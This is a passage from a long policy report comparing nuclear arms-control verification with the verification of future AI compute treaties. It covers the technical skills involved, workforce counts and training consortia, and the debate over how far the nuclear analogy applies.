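The people who work on a secret AI project could also expose it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and many more people build and maintain the data centres. Hiding a data centre under water would probably mean hiring one of the few companies that have built one there, and its staff might talk. Baker's group warns that this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Detecting hidden projects requires people who can read satellite images,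 follow shipments and company records, and conduct interviews.

### The skills, and who teaches them

The table shows the main skill for each task, where people usually learn it and the nearest equivalent in nuclear verification.

| Task | Main skill | Discipline that teaches it | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip against its design | Imaging a chip and reconstructing its circuit | Electrical engineering, materials science | Checking a nuclear plant's layout against its declared design |
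| Secure boot and attestation | Finding weaknesses in low-level software and key storage | Computer security | Signed readings from unmanned seismic stations |
| Network taps | Capturing fast traffic and finding hidden signals in it | Network and optical engineering | IAEA surveillance cameras |
| Power and other sensors | Estimating computing work from indirect measurements | Physics, electrical engineering, statistics | Estimating a test's yield from its seismic waves |
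| Re-execution | Reproducing a job exactly and designing the sample | Machine-learning engineering, statistics | Re-measuring a sample of declared nuclear material |
| Proofs of computation | Designing proof systems and making them fast | Cryptography, mathematics | Zero-knowledge warhead inspection |
| Hidden data centres | Combining images, trade records and testimony | Remote sensing, intelligence analysis | The search for undeclared nuclear sites |

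Most of these skills belong to computer science and engineering. Baker and colleagues say experience in computer-security research will be especially useful. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists the participants' fields as machine learning, cryptography, systems and hardware security, and does not mention physics or arms control.

The policy-literate physicist's skills matter most where measurements are indirect. The chip-hours problem closely resembles the dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. In both cases, an analyst must use a reading and an uncertain formula to estimate how large a violation could be hidden by the margin of error. Reporting only the best estimate or only the worst case will mislead the minister.

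Measuring against an opponent is a specialised skill. Several of the security experts whom Baker's group interviewed said that treaty verification differed from the threats they usually study. A bank that worries about hackers can normally trust the company that made its computers. Under a treaty, the chip's designer, the factory, the data centre's owner and the user might all be working together against the verifier. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) similarly distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one that somebody else controls. A good verifier would need to learn from arms-control scientists, who have always done the second kind of checking, and from computer-security researchers, who know far more about how the machines fail.

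Explaining the remaining doubt is the skill engineering courses are least likely to teach. If a re-run doesn't match the original, the cause may be a violation, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. A party that had cheated would blame one of the innocent causes. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how an investigation would determine whether a mismatch came from error or bad faith, and cites the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against jumping to conclusions.

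The table is a forecast of what the work will involve. Los Alamos can test its trainees on real plutonium, but nobody has yet inspected a data centre under an AI treaty. Most of the tools are still designs, and few outsiders have tried to break them. Baker's group found a plausible answer to every method of cheating it thought of, but a real opponent would have more time and more people. One of the group's interviewees said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security chip they had got hold of.

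The designs are also changing quickly. In a June 2026 draft, Cankaya treated network taps as the standard method and zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for later. Cankaya has since called the draft outdated, because the proofs look practical sooner than expected and there may be less intrusive ways to collect the evidence than taps. A training course planned around the draft would already need revising.

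The draft also included a question for readers about how much secret computing would defeat a treaty's purpose. James Fisk could not get Washington to answer a similar kind of question in 1958.

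## Workforce counts: nuclear verification and AI verification

Nobody keeps a register of people who can verify whether a rival is complying with a treaty. The closest nuclear equivalent comes from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads and tries to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It funds universities to train nuclear scientists, and the universities report what those scientists went on to do. AI verification has no funder of that size, and its workforce figures are estimates by people who work in the field or want it to grow.

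### The university consortia

In 2011, NNSA founded the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a group of universities led by Berkeley. Its director, Jasmina Vujic, said in the founding announcement, *SUCCESS PIPELINE to Pair Leading Universities with National Laboratories*, that the country needed new experts "to succeed the professionals in the field who are now retiring". Doty and Bundy had worried about the same thing in the early 1970s.

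The consortium received $50 million over its first ten years. *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts* (Vujic and Goldblum, 2021) lists 551 people it had supported and 311 degrees, 114 of them doctorates. Each student had a supervisor at the university and a mentor at a national laboratory, and had to attend one summer programme at a laboratory and one "boot camp" on nuclear policy. The Los Alamos summer programme is named after Robert Keepin, who started the laboratory's safeguards work. Michael Nacht, once Doty's deputy at Harvard, led the policy side.

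Not every student can have followed the boot-camp rule. Consortium students took 101 places at the two policy camps between 2012 and 2020, fewer than the number of doctorates alone. Some graduates probably left as good nuclear scientists who knew little about treaties.

About 43 percent of the alumni worked at national laboratories or elsewhere in government. Vujic and Goldblum count the two together, and "government" includes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni worked on verification and how many on warheads.

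The 43 percent is also a share of fewer people than the 551 the consortium supported. Over the decade, 131 alumni had held a laboratory or government job at some point, so if 43 percent of all alumni still held one, there were at most about 305 alumni. The rest of the 551 were presumably current students, professors and staff. Dividing $50 million by 131 gives about $380,000 for each person who went into this kind of work. That overstates the cost of training, since the money also paid for research that produced 364 journal papers. On the other hand, some of the 131 would have joined a laboratory anyway.

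In 2014, NNSA started a second consortium, the Consortium for Verification Technology, led by the University of Michigan. It received $25 million over five years for work on arms control and safeguards, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant*. One of its doctoral fellows, Matthew Krupcale, studied how the atmosphere carries material, which helps analysts trace radioactive gas back to a test. He is now on the research staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the lab. A successor consortium began in 2019 with another $25 million and planned to take at least 200 students, according to the University of Michigan's *Nuclear nonproliferation* (2019).

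| Award | Consortium | Members | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, latest renewal 2025 | Nuclear Science and Security Consortium | 9 universities and 6 laboratories in the latest round | $50 million over ten years, then two grants of $25 million |
| 2014 | Consortium for Verification Technology | Led by the University of Michigan | $25 million over five years |
| 2019 | Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification | 14 universities, 13 laboratories | $25 million |
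| 2023 | Nuclear forensics consortium | 16 universities, led by the University of Florida | $25 million over five years |
| 2024 | Consortium for Enabling Technologies and Innovation; Enabling Capabilities in Technology Consortium | 15 colleges and universities and 8 laboratories in the second | Up to $50 million over five years for the two |

None of the three newest consortia has "verification" in its name. Two cover broader subjects, and the one that NNSA (2023) announced covers a neighbouring subject, nuclear forensics, which means working out where a sample of nuclear material came from. Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024) lists workforce development for the national laboratories as one purpose of the 2024 awards. Students who learn to detect radiation for one purpose can use the skill for another, so the change of name may have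 little effect on what they know and more on what they think the job is.

Four of these grants are running in 2026, at up to $5 million a year each. NNSA (2025) quotes an official, Matt Napoli, saying the Berkeley consortium was "building a pipeline of potential future NNSA employees". The Berkeley grant has averaged $5 million a year since 2011, and inflation has cut the value of that sum by about 30 percent.

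Plenty of young people want to join. NNSA also runs a graduate fellowship that places people in its own offices and in the departments of State and Commerce. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program Annual Report* covers the class of 2024–25, which had 65 fellows from 37 universities. It reports a record 333 applicants, 40 percent more than the year before.

### Safeguards specialists

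In a survey from around 2009, more than 80 percent of the Americans who described themselves as international safeguards specialists were over 44, more than 40 percent were over 55, and nearly 20 percent were over 60. A forecast from the same period predicted that 82 percent of the laboratories' 2009 safeguards experts would leave. This is consistent with the survey, since a person who was 45 in 2009 turned 60 in 2024.

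NNSA had launched its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative in 2008, partly to find replacements. *International Safeguards Education and Training Pilot Programs Summary Report*, by Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues, describes the initiative's first training pilots, a joint effort by staff from Livermore, Los Alamos, Texas A&M University and the Monterey Institute of International Studies. The laboratories still recruit this way, for example through PNNL's *Safeguards Internship Program*.

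If the forecast was right, most people now doing safeguards work in American laboratories started after 2009. An age survey is useful for predicting retirements because people age at a known rate, but it can't measure whether replacements know what the retired experts knew.

### Geneva and Iraq

The consortia train people in laboratories. Jennie Gromoll, a senior adviser in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, argued in a 2021 essay that weapons inspectors used to learn their trade outside laboratories, in settings that are now largely inactive. *Introduction to the Symposium on New Challenges in Weapons Inspection* summarises her argument, which drew on her career. She had represented ACDA in the Geneva talks on banning chemical weapons and then served as a UN inspector in Iraq.

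The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated in sessions of about six weeks, and then the delegations went home to adjust their positions. Scientists, lawyers and policy officials worked on the same articles. Junior members learned how nearly fifty countries thought about their own security, as well as the technical details of how states build and use weapons. When the Chemical Weapons Convention was ready in the early 1990s, many delegates moved to The Hague to set up the organisation that enforces it.

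After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Nobody had done such inspections before, and there was no course to prepare people for them. Scientists, soldiers, computer experts and linguists planned each inspection together in Bahrain, and the IAEA's nuclear teams worked alongside them. The inspectors checked the declarations that Iraq called "full, final and complete" and found weapons programmes that it had left out.

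By 2021 the Geneva conference had gone twenty years without an active arms control negotiation, and the UN inspections in Iraq had ended in 2007. Gromoll lists other obstacles: most internships in the field pay little or nothing, there are few entry-level jobs, foundations have shifted their money to cyber security and AI, mid-career staff burn out, and the inspection agencies often employed people on contracts of only seven years. An agency that employed all its staff this way would have to replace about 14 percent of them every year, and would lose them once they were experienced.

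She wanted governments and universities to share teaching materials, run more inspection exercises and pay for long-term careers. She thought some existing efforts were worth copying, including an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament and an EU network of about a hundred think tanks and universities.

The essay contains no head counts, and Gromoll admits that the damage is hard to quantify. It is also one official's account of a system she benefited from, and it covers chemical and biological inspectors as well as nuclear ones. The IAEA doesn't fit the story so well, because it has kept hiring inspectors and sending every new one to Los Alamos through years without negotiations. The Iraq teams don't fit well either. They succeeded without any pipeline because their scientists and soldiers already knew their own subjects.

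Mayhew and colleagues have been trying to replace some of the training that people used to get in Geneva. The 25 officials at their three-day workshop in Vienna came from every UN regional group and from states with and without nuclear weapons. They practised handling problems that negotiators face, such as how much intrusion to accept for how much confidence, and how personal relations and language can affect talks. Afterwards the organisers assessed the workshop and collected lessons from former negotiators. The workshop was much shorter than the sessions Gromoll remembers, which lasted six weeks and were held repeatedly.

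The biographies in the Vienna report also indicate where this kind of expertise came from. Laura Rockwood has worked in the field for more than 35 years and was the principal author of the model agreement that gave the IAEA stronger inspection rights. Nikolai Sokov helped negotiate the INF treaty and both START treaties. Michael Edinger has over 30 years of experience, 15 of them at the State Department, and Adam Bernstein spent nearly three decades at American national laboratories. All four started before the long gap in negotiations. There has been no negotiation to send the 25 participants to, so nobody can yet say whether they learned enough from these four.

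### Guarding the weapons

*Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a Stimson Center paper funded by NNSA, studied a much larger group, the Americans who protect nuclear weapons, material and power plants. Between September 2024 and March 2026, McAllister read the official reports, interviewed 17 people and held an online roundtable for 12. Some invited officials missed the roundtable because of a government shutdown. A sample this small can't be used to estimate the size of a problem, but it is good for finding out why people leave.

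The laboratories, plants and offices that NNSA oversees employ about 62,000 people, all but about 2,000 of them contractors. About 11,000 (18 percent) could retire now, and more than half have been at their site for less than five years. A 2022 RAND study, which McAllister cites, called this age distribution an "age bathtub", with many people at the start of their careers, many near the end and few in between. That leaves few mid-career people to take over when the oldest leave.

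NNSA also has fewer federal staff than it says it needs. In 2020 it calculated that it would need 2,369 people by 2026, but its budget request for 2026 was for 2,003, about 15 percent fewer. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 350 NNSA employees and then rehired them.

Most of the 62,000 have nothing to do with treaties, so these figures are not a count of verification experts. But the military figures illustrate how a head count can mislead. Navy security posts for nuclear weapons fall within a career field that was 95 percent full in January 2026, and Air Force officials estimated a similar rate for their own nuclear posts. But those officials told McAllister that they had too few mid-level officers with specialised experience in nuclear security, and that they kept the nuclear posts full by leaving others empty.

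McAllister relies on a 2022 NNSA report to explain why the laboratories and plants struggle to hire and keep people. The report mainly blamed NNSA's controls on pay, poor offices and a lack of contracts to keep retiring experts on as advisers, and mentioned the difficulty of getting security clearances only briefly. McAllister's own recommendations include more secondments, cross-training and a deliberate effort to record what people know before they retire. Participants at the roundtable said that specialists in protecting industrial equipment from hackers were scarce and expensive. AI verification will need people with similar skills.

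### Fifteen, forty, fifty or a hundred

Four figures for the AI field give very different impressions of its size.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 | tomsmilton, August 2026 | Full-time engineers worldwide |
| Barely 50 | IFP, August 2026 | People working on technical AI verification, "by some optimistic measures" |
| About 40 | Cankaya, on a workshop in Berkeley | People who attended, from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profit groups |
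| Over 100 | *AViD Workshop 2026*, May 2026 | Researchers and engineers at a one-day meeting on evidence about AI systems in general |

The lowest figure is from Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, who writes as tomsmilton. He also estimates that fewer than a dozen projects exist, that fewer than three of them have more than five full-time staff, and that the field has spent less than £15 million in total on technical work aimed at international coordination. The total could be as low as £5–10 million. Fifteen engineers across ten or eleven projects is about one and a half per project, so most projects must consist of one person or several people working part-time.

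The staff and spending figures are at least consistent with each other. I assume an engineer costs £200,000 a year, including equipment and overheads. A team of 15 would then cost £3 million a year, so £5–10 million would have paid for two or three years of work.

IFP gives no method for its figure of 50. The phrase "optimistic measures" suggests that the figure includes part-time researchers, and perhaps policy people too. The two estimates could easily both be right, because the larger one would include people Milton's leaves out, such as a RAND analyst who writes about treaty verification or a doctoral student who builds a prototype for one thesis chapter.

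Workshop attendance figures do not measure how many people work on AI verification, because those who come may be curious, looking for a job or funding the work, and some who do the work will have stayed at home. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, initiated the Berkeley workshop. Cankaya names participants from several small organisations, including the hardware-security company TamperSec, and says that two of them attended in a personal capacity. Over two days, participants mostly agreed on what a first working system should look like, with the prover declaring its jobs and the verifier checking them through devices added to the data centre.

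The larger meeting took place on 17 May 2026 beside a major computer-security conference, which made it easy for people to drop in. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes talks by academics on subjects such as proving that software has no bugs or finding signs of tampering in hardware. Much of this work also has customers who don't care about treaties, such as companies that want proof of which AI model is answering them. A security researcher who attended could help with treaty verification but might never have thought about it.

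Adding the figures together would count some people more than once. Gabriel Kulp, for example, attended the Berkeley workshop, led a discussion at the May meeting and co-wrote the Baker report.

Both August estimates come from people with a reason to make the field look small. Milton wants the British government to start a verification team and says £10 million would put Britain in the lead, which is true only if hardly anybody else is working on verification. He says openly that Amodo is "talking our own book". IFP wants the US government to pay for a consortium. But a field this small can be counted by listing the people in it, and Milton is well placed to know them. I trust his 15 as a count of full-time engineers, and read the 50 as an upper estimate of those who spend much of their time on the subject.

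Either way, AI verification is a tiny field by nuclear standards. The Berkeley nuclear consortium alone involved 63 professors and close to 200 laboratory scientists. The four NNSA consortia running in 2026 can together spend up to $20 million a year, about as much as Milton's upper limit for the total ever spent on AI verification.

Mainland China may have almost no one working on AI treaty verification. Cankaya reported that workshop participants found a young AI safety community there, but that a community working on verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent". By contrast, participants in the 1958 conference had Soviet seismologists to debate with.

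### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

No university offers a degree in AI verification, so for now people learn it by building the equipment. The hardware they need is expensive, which limits how many places can teach the work. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack-scale system over $3 million.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two of them. One is Amodo itself, in Sheffield, which is building a pilot system with network taps and re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It compares re-runs with the originals using a method called DiFR, which is meant to tell ordinary rounding differences from a real substitution. Its engineers also work on hashing network traffic, reading a chip's activity from its power use, and proving that a chip's memory has been wiped. These are among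 the skills the desk studies listed, and one small group has to make them work together.

Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, decides what to test and publishes its findings, including the failures. This is the closest thing in the field to the Los Alamos classroom, because the attackers know what they did and can check whether the verifier detected it. A few months of this work should teach an engineer more about cheating than reading design papers would.

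Milton suggests a similar test in Sheffield, in which Britain's AI Security Institute would try to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model and see whether Amodo's system detects it.

Neither firm seems to have published test results yet. Both were hiring researchers and engineers in May 2026, as was RAND. The organisers of the May workshop advertised small research grants, a week-long hackathon in Cambridge and an incubator for founding new organisations, all with June deadlines. There is as yet no record of how many people these openings brought into the field or how long those people stayed, so nobody can calculate turnover for AI verification as McAllister could for the nuclear sites.

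The red team's results would be a better measure of readiness for an inspection than another head count. Fifteen engineers whose system had survived a year of attacks would be better prepared than fifty whose system nobody had tried to break.

### Talks and steady employers

The nuclear workforce counts suggest that the supply of technical specialists depends on employers, while the supply of negotiators and treaty inspectors depends on negotiations. NNSA's consortia expanded between 2011 and 2025, a period with very little arms control after New START, because the laboratories needed staff for weapons work and nonproliferation regardless of diplomacy. The IAEA has kept training inspectors because it also needs staff regardless of diplomacy. The numbers of negotiators and treaty inspectors have suffered from the long gap in negotiations that Gromoll describes. University seismology had neither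 a permanent employer nor a treaty to sustain its funding during the 1970s, and its funding shrank.

This pattern appears in a few cases, and the talks may not have produced the experts. A government that wants a treaty tends to open talks and hire experts at about the same time.

AI verification currently has neither kind of support. No governments are negotiating a treaty that would need it, and its employers are mostly startups and non-profit groups funded by grants. Several groups want to expand the field, but a chip engineer who joins today can't know whether the job will exist in five years.

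The Iraq inspections are the best reason to think that a small field could grow quickly. The UN recruited inspectors who already had the underlying skills, and there are far more than 50 chip engineers, cryptographers and security researchers. But most of them have never had to check the work of a government that was trying to deceive them. Gromoll's colleagues learned to do this in Iraq, where they had the Security Council's authority to inspect, which AI inspectors would not have.

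## Comparative studies: how far the nuclear case applies to AI

A field of fifteen engineers is a problem only if a treaty might one day have to wait for more. Advocates of expanding it tend to take that for granted. Amodo, for example, credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development" and wants the same for AI. Written out in full, the case for copying the nuclear training programmes has four premises:

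1. A shortage of experts limited nuclear agreements.
2. The programmes supplied the experts who were missing.
3. AI verification needs a similar mix of skills.
4. There is time to train people for it, and demand for them.

Researchers have compared nuclear and AI verification several times, mostly to see whether the institutions or methods carry over. Hardly any of these comparisons cover training, so they test the argument only indirectly.

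### Experts and politics

The first premise conflicts with Panda and McKeon's view that politics was the main obstacle to nuclear verification. They expect the same for AI. The history of the test bans supports their view, because a complete ban came nearly three decades after seismologists were ready to monitor one.

In April 2026 about 60 arms-control professionals, graduate students and early-career researchers spent two days working with the arms-control datasets of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which takes its name from the Swedish negotiator. One group, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether governments check the most dangerous weapons most closely. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

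- how many checking mechanisms the agreement has
- how much inspectors may see
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically or on request
- what it provides about each country's own satellites and sensors
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, automatic inspections and coverage each have 1.5, and the other two have lower weights.

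| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. But START I scored 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though both deal with weapons that could kill millions. The group attributed this gap to the United States and the Soviet Union having equal reason to demand strict checks on each other and equal power to insist on them. It concluded that treaties among many countries get weaker checks.

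The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation. Six powers negotiated it with Iran, but only Iran's nuclear programme came under inspection, which Iran accepted in return for relief from sanctions. The Antarctic Treaty's score is also odd, because the treaty lets observers from its leading members go anywhere on the continent at any time, which is more than START allowed. The score may reward detailed procedures more than freedom to inspect. The top three agreements are all between Washington and Moscow, so they are closer to one case than to three. The ranking suggests that politics matters but can't show how much, because nobody scored the political conditions.

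Asking why agreements broke down is a more direct test. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five security arrangements, describing each one's purpose, powers, governance, and a case in which a country broke the rules or was accused of doing so. The last column below is an interpretation of those cases.

| Arrangement | What went wrong | Apparent reason |
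|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Iran hid nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The United States left the resulting deal in 2018, and Iran then reduced its compliance | Concealment, then a change of American policy |
| START treaties | Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended New START in February 2023 | The war in Ukraine |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections | A government willing to defy the rules |
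| Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports of arms and related technology | Russia allegedly blocked updates to the control lists | Decisions need consensus |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it | No inspections |

None of the five agreements seems to have failed for lack of trained people. Even in Iran, inspectors were held back mainly by the old focus on declared sites, which was a limit on their powers more than on their skill. But Wasil and colleagues did not ask about staffing, and a set of existing agreements can't include a treaty that was never made because the negotiators knew too little.

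The failed talks on a complete test ban come closest to such a case. Better seismology in 1959 would have corrected the inflated American estimates of Soviet earthquakes and narrowed the dispute, although Khrushchev or the Senate might still have blocked a deal.

So there is little evidence that more experts would have produced more treaties. Experts did affect how much doubt politicians had to argue about, and how well prepared a delegation was when its leaders wanted an agreement. Panda and McKeon reach much the same practical conclusion and want technical work on AI verification to start now, even if a political opening looks unlikely.

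Baker also argues for starting early because each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to.

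### Inspectors trained after the treaty

The second premise is true of some jobs but not others. Vela funded the training of seismologists long before there were any limits on underground tests to monitor. The United States, by contrast, trained its missile inspectors after signing the INF Treaty in December 1987. It created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency trained the inspectors, organised their visits and escorted the other side's inspectors around American sites.

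It could do this fast because the work was fairly simple. Baker describes on-site inspection under the American-Soviet treaties as mostly simple measurement, and counting missiles or measuring a canister doesn't require a doctorate. AI verification would have similar jobs, such as checking serial numbers on chips against a list. A government could probably wait to train people for these jobs until it had signed an agreement.

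Designing verification methods takes much longer. American analysts argued for years before they understood how the rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves, and no agency could have done that work between a treaty's signature and the first inspection. If governments copy the nuclear programmes for AI, the people worth training in advance are those who will build the tools, find their weaknesses and estimate their errors.

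### Secrets, signals and chips

Whether AI verification needs skills similar to those used in nuclear verification depends on how alike the things being checked are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Baker and Hatz, 2025) lists many of the main differences.

| | Nuclear verification | AI compute verification |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secrets | Mostly governments and their laboratories | Mostly companies |
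| Physical signs | Radiation, seismic waves, missiles that satellites can see | Large buildings, power use, heat; the software itself gives off nothing |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
| Ordinary uses | Mainly power stations, medicine and research | Most of the economy |
| Pace of change | Decades | Months |
| Experts on the other side | Many Soviet physicists and seismologists | Very few known in China |

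Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because making this material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and because it is rare and radioactive. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, since few companies can make them, but they emit no radiation that would help an inspector find a hidden stock. A thief can also copy a stolen AI model and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has no plutonium.

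Company ownership changes who must consent to an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington where more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed this issue. They contrasted the Manhattan Project, which the government ran for less than $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres, most of it private. The US government can order a weapons laboratory to admit Russian inspectors, but it would need a company's agreement or a law to admit them to that company's data centre.

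This also affects training. A young physicist could learn about warheads by getting a security clearance and a job at Livermore, and could then advise the government that owned the secrets. The closest equivalent in AI is a job at a company that has its own reasons to favour or resist a rule and may limit what its staff say afterwards.

Participants at the Washington meeting also said that policymakers often don't know enough about current models to write precise rules, while developers often know little about nuclear operations. They were talking mainly about AI in nuclear command systems, but treaty drafting has the same difficulty. People who could speak to both policymakers and technical experts were also scarce in Geneva in 1958.

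In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She considered how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discussed three of them in detail.

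**Public information.** The agency's software collects news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts check the labels, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a similar system for AI without anyone's permission, and Krawec rates this as highly feasible.

**Voluntary reports.** Some countries tell the agency more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish documents on the risks and abilities of their models, and they could add incident reports or the results of outside audits. She rates this moderately feasible, because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

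**Inventories.** A nuclear plant must give the agency an itemised list of its material. A data centre could list its chips and other equipment, but this would work only if some body had the power to demand the list. Krawec rates the feasibility of this approach as low.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they are highest for the methods from which a verifier would learn least. A database of public information is easy to build because it contains only what people have already made public. The agency's confidence comes from comparing that information with the inventories and its own on-site measurements. Still, the exercise is good evidence that some nuclear skills transfer almost unchanged. An analyst who has spent years comparing a country's declarations with its trade records and satellite pictures could do the same for chips. A physicist who measures plutonium would have to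 learn a new instrument but would be familiar with estimating an unknown quantity from an indirect reading.

### Obstacles one at a time or all together

Baker's 2023 study is the most thorough case for optimism. It covers three types of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and American-Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. He used a textbook, the treaty texts, institutional reports and the account of Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. He looked for the pressures that shaped verification, including cost, commercial secrecy, national pride and the wish to avoid new laws. Then, for each obstacle that AI verification is likely to meet, he asked whether a successful nuclear verification system had overcome a similar one that was at least as hard.

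He found one for each, provided that governments prepare. AI developers will worry about disclosing where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspecting chips will cost money, but his rough calculations put the direct cost no higher than what countries accept for safeguards, as long as the rules cover only very large AI projects in data centres. His answer to the third obstacle, the lack of legal precedents, is the small first system. With this preparation, he concluded, the challenges would become "historically manageable".

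Daley doubts that anyone can assess the obstacles separately. His central claim is that they affect one another in AI, "so that an improvement in one can worsen another". His example is an imagined agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing before it starts. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong.

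Re-running more jobs gives the secretariat more certainty but exposes more of the laboratory's private code and data. Suppose a laboratory has falsified ten jobs. If the secretariat re-runs a random 1 percent of all jobs, it has about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one false job. Re-running 10 percent raises the chance to 65 percent, but the secretariat's computers then handle ten times as much private code and data. The laboratory will want to hide more of the contents, which leaves the other government less certain. Opponents of the treaty at home can point to that uncertainty and demand still more access. Better AI worsens this conflict, because a tool that is good at spotting violations in the records is also good at working out how the laboratory trains its models.

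The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency exposes weaknesses as well as compliance. Nuclear scientists faced this problem on the *Slava*, and Princeton's matching inspection was one answer to it. Harack (2026) similarly argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing government or company secrets.

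If cryptographic proofs become fast enough for large models, a verifier could check more jobs without seeing more secrets, and a large part of Daley's cycle would stop. The proofs are improving quickly but are still far too slow to cover every job. They also wouldn't detect undeclared chips, which a senator opposed to the treaty could always ask about. Baker is probably right that each obstacle has a precedent, but Daley has found a difficulty that precedents alone can't settle, and only a trial of the whole system would show how serious it is.

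Daley also thinks the nuclear analogy is "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties worked partly because neither side could hope to escape destruction, so both gained from a stable balance. In AI, a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival of anything. Neither verification nor a supply of good verifiers can create a shared interest in restraint.

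### Critics of the analogy

In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, nuclear specialists Panda and Christopher David LaRoche criticized the wider habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes their point that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful technology that anybody can use and improve. Two weeks later, in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) added that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

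Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a related objection in AI Frontiers in 2025. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. A treaty can require most countries to give up nuclear weapons entirely, but it could not do the same for software that their hospitals, banks and armies all use.

Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may later help someone do great harm. She thinks both cases show the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

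Most of this criticism is about which rules to adopt and which institutions to build, so it does little to weaken the case for training people to check whatever rules governments adopt. Panda evidently agrees, since he and McKeon call verification one of the places where the "otherwise troubled" analogy offers useful guidance. But the point about public release does affect what verifiers should learn. Once a company publishes a model for download, counting chips cannot undo the release, so verifiers would have to check the model beforehand, during training or testing.

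Hatz defends the analogy in a different way. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and argues that critics overlook what many of them use the analogy for. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and adapt them. Others look for warnings, which can be valuable precisely because the two cases differ. One such warning is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in the American lead. Still others cite the same plan to show that ambitious proposals can get a serious hearing.

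That is fair, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute. If similarities are useful as models and differences are useful as warnings, no comparison could turn out useless. A better question for each use is whether people can learn something from the nuclear case that they couldn't learn by looking at AI directly. For training experts, they can, since AI verification has no training history of its own.

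### Decades or months

AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

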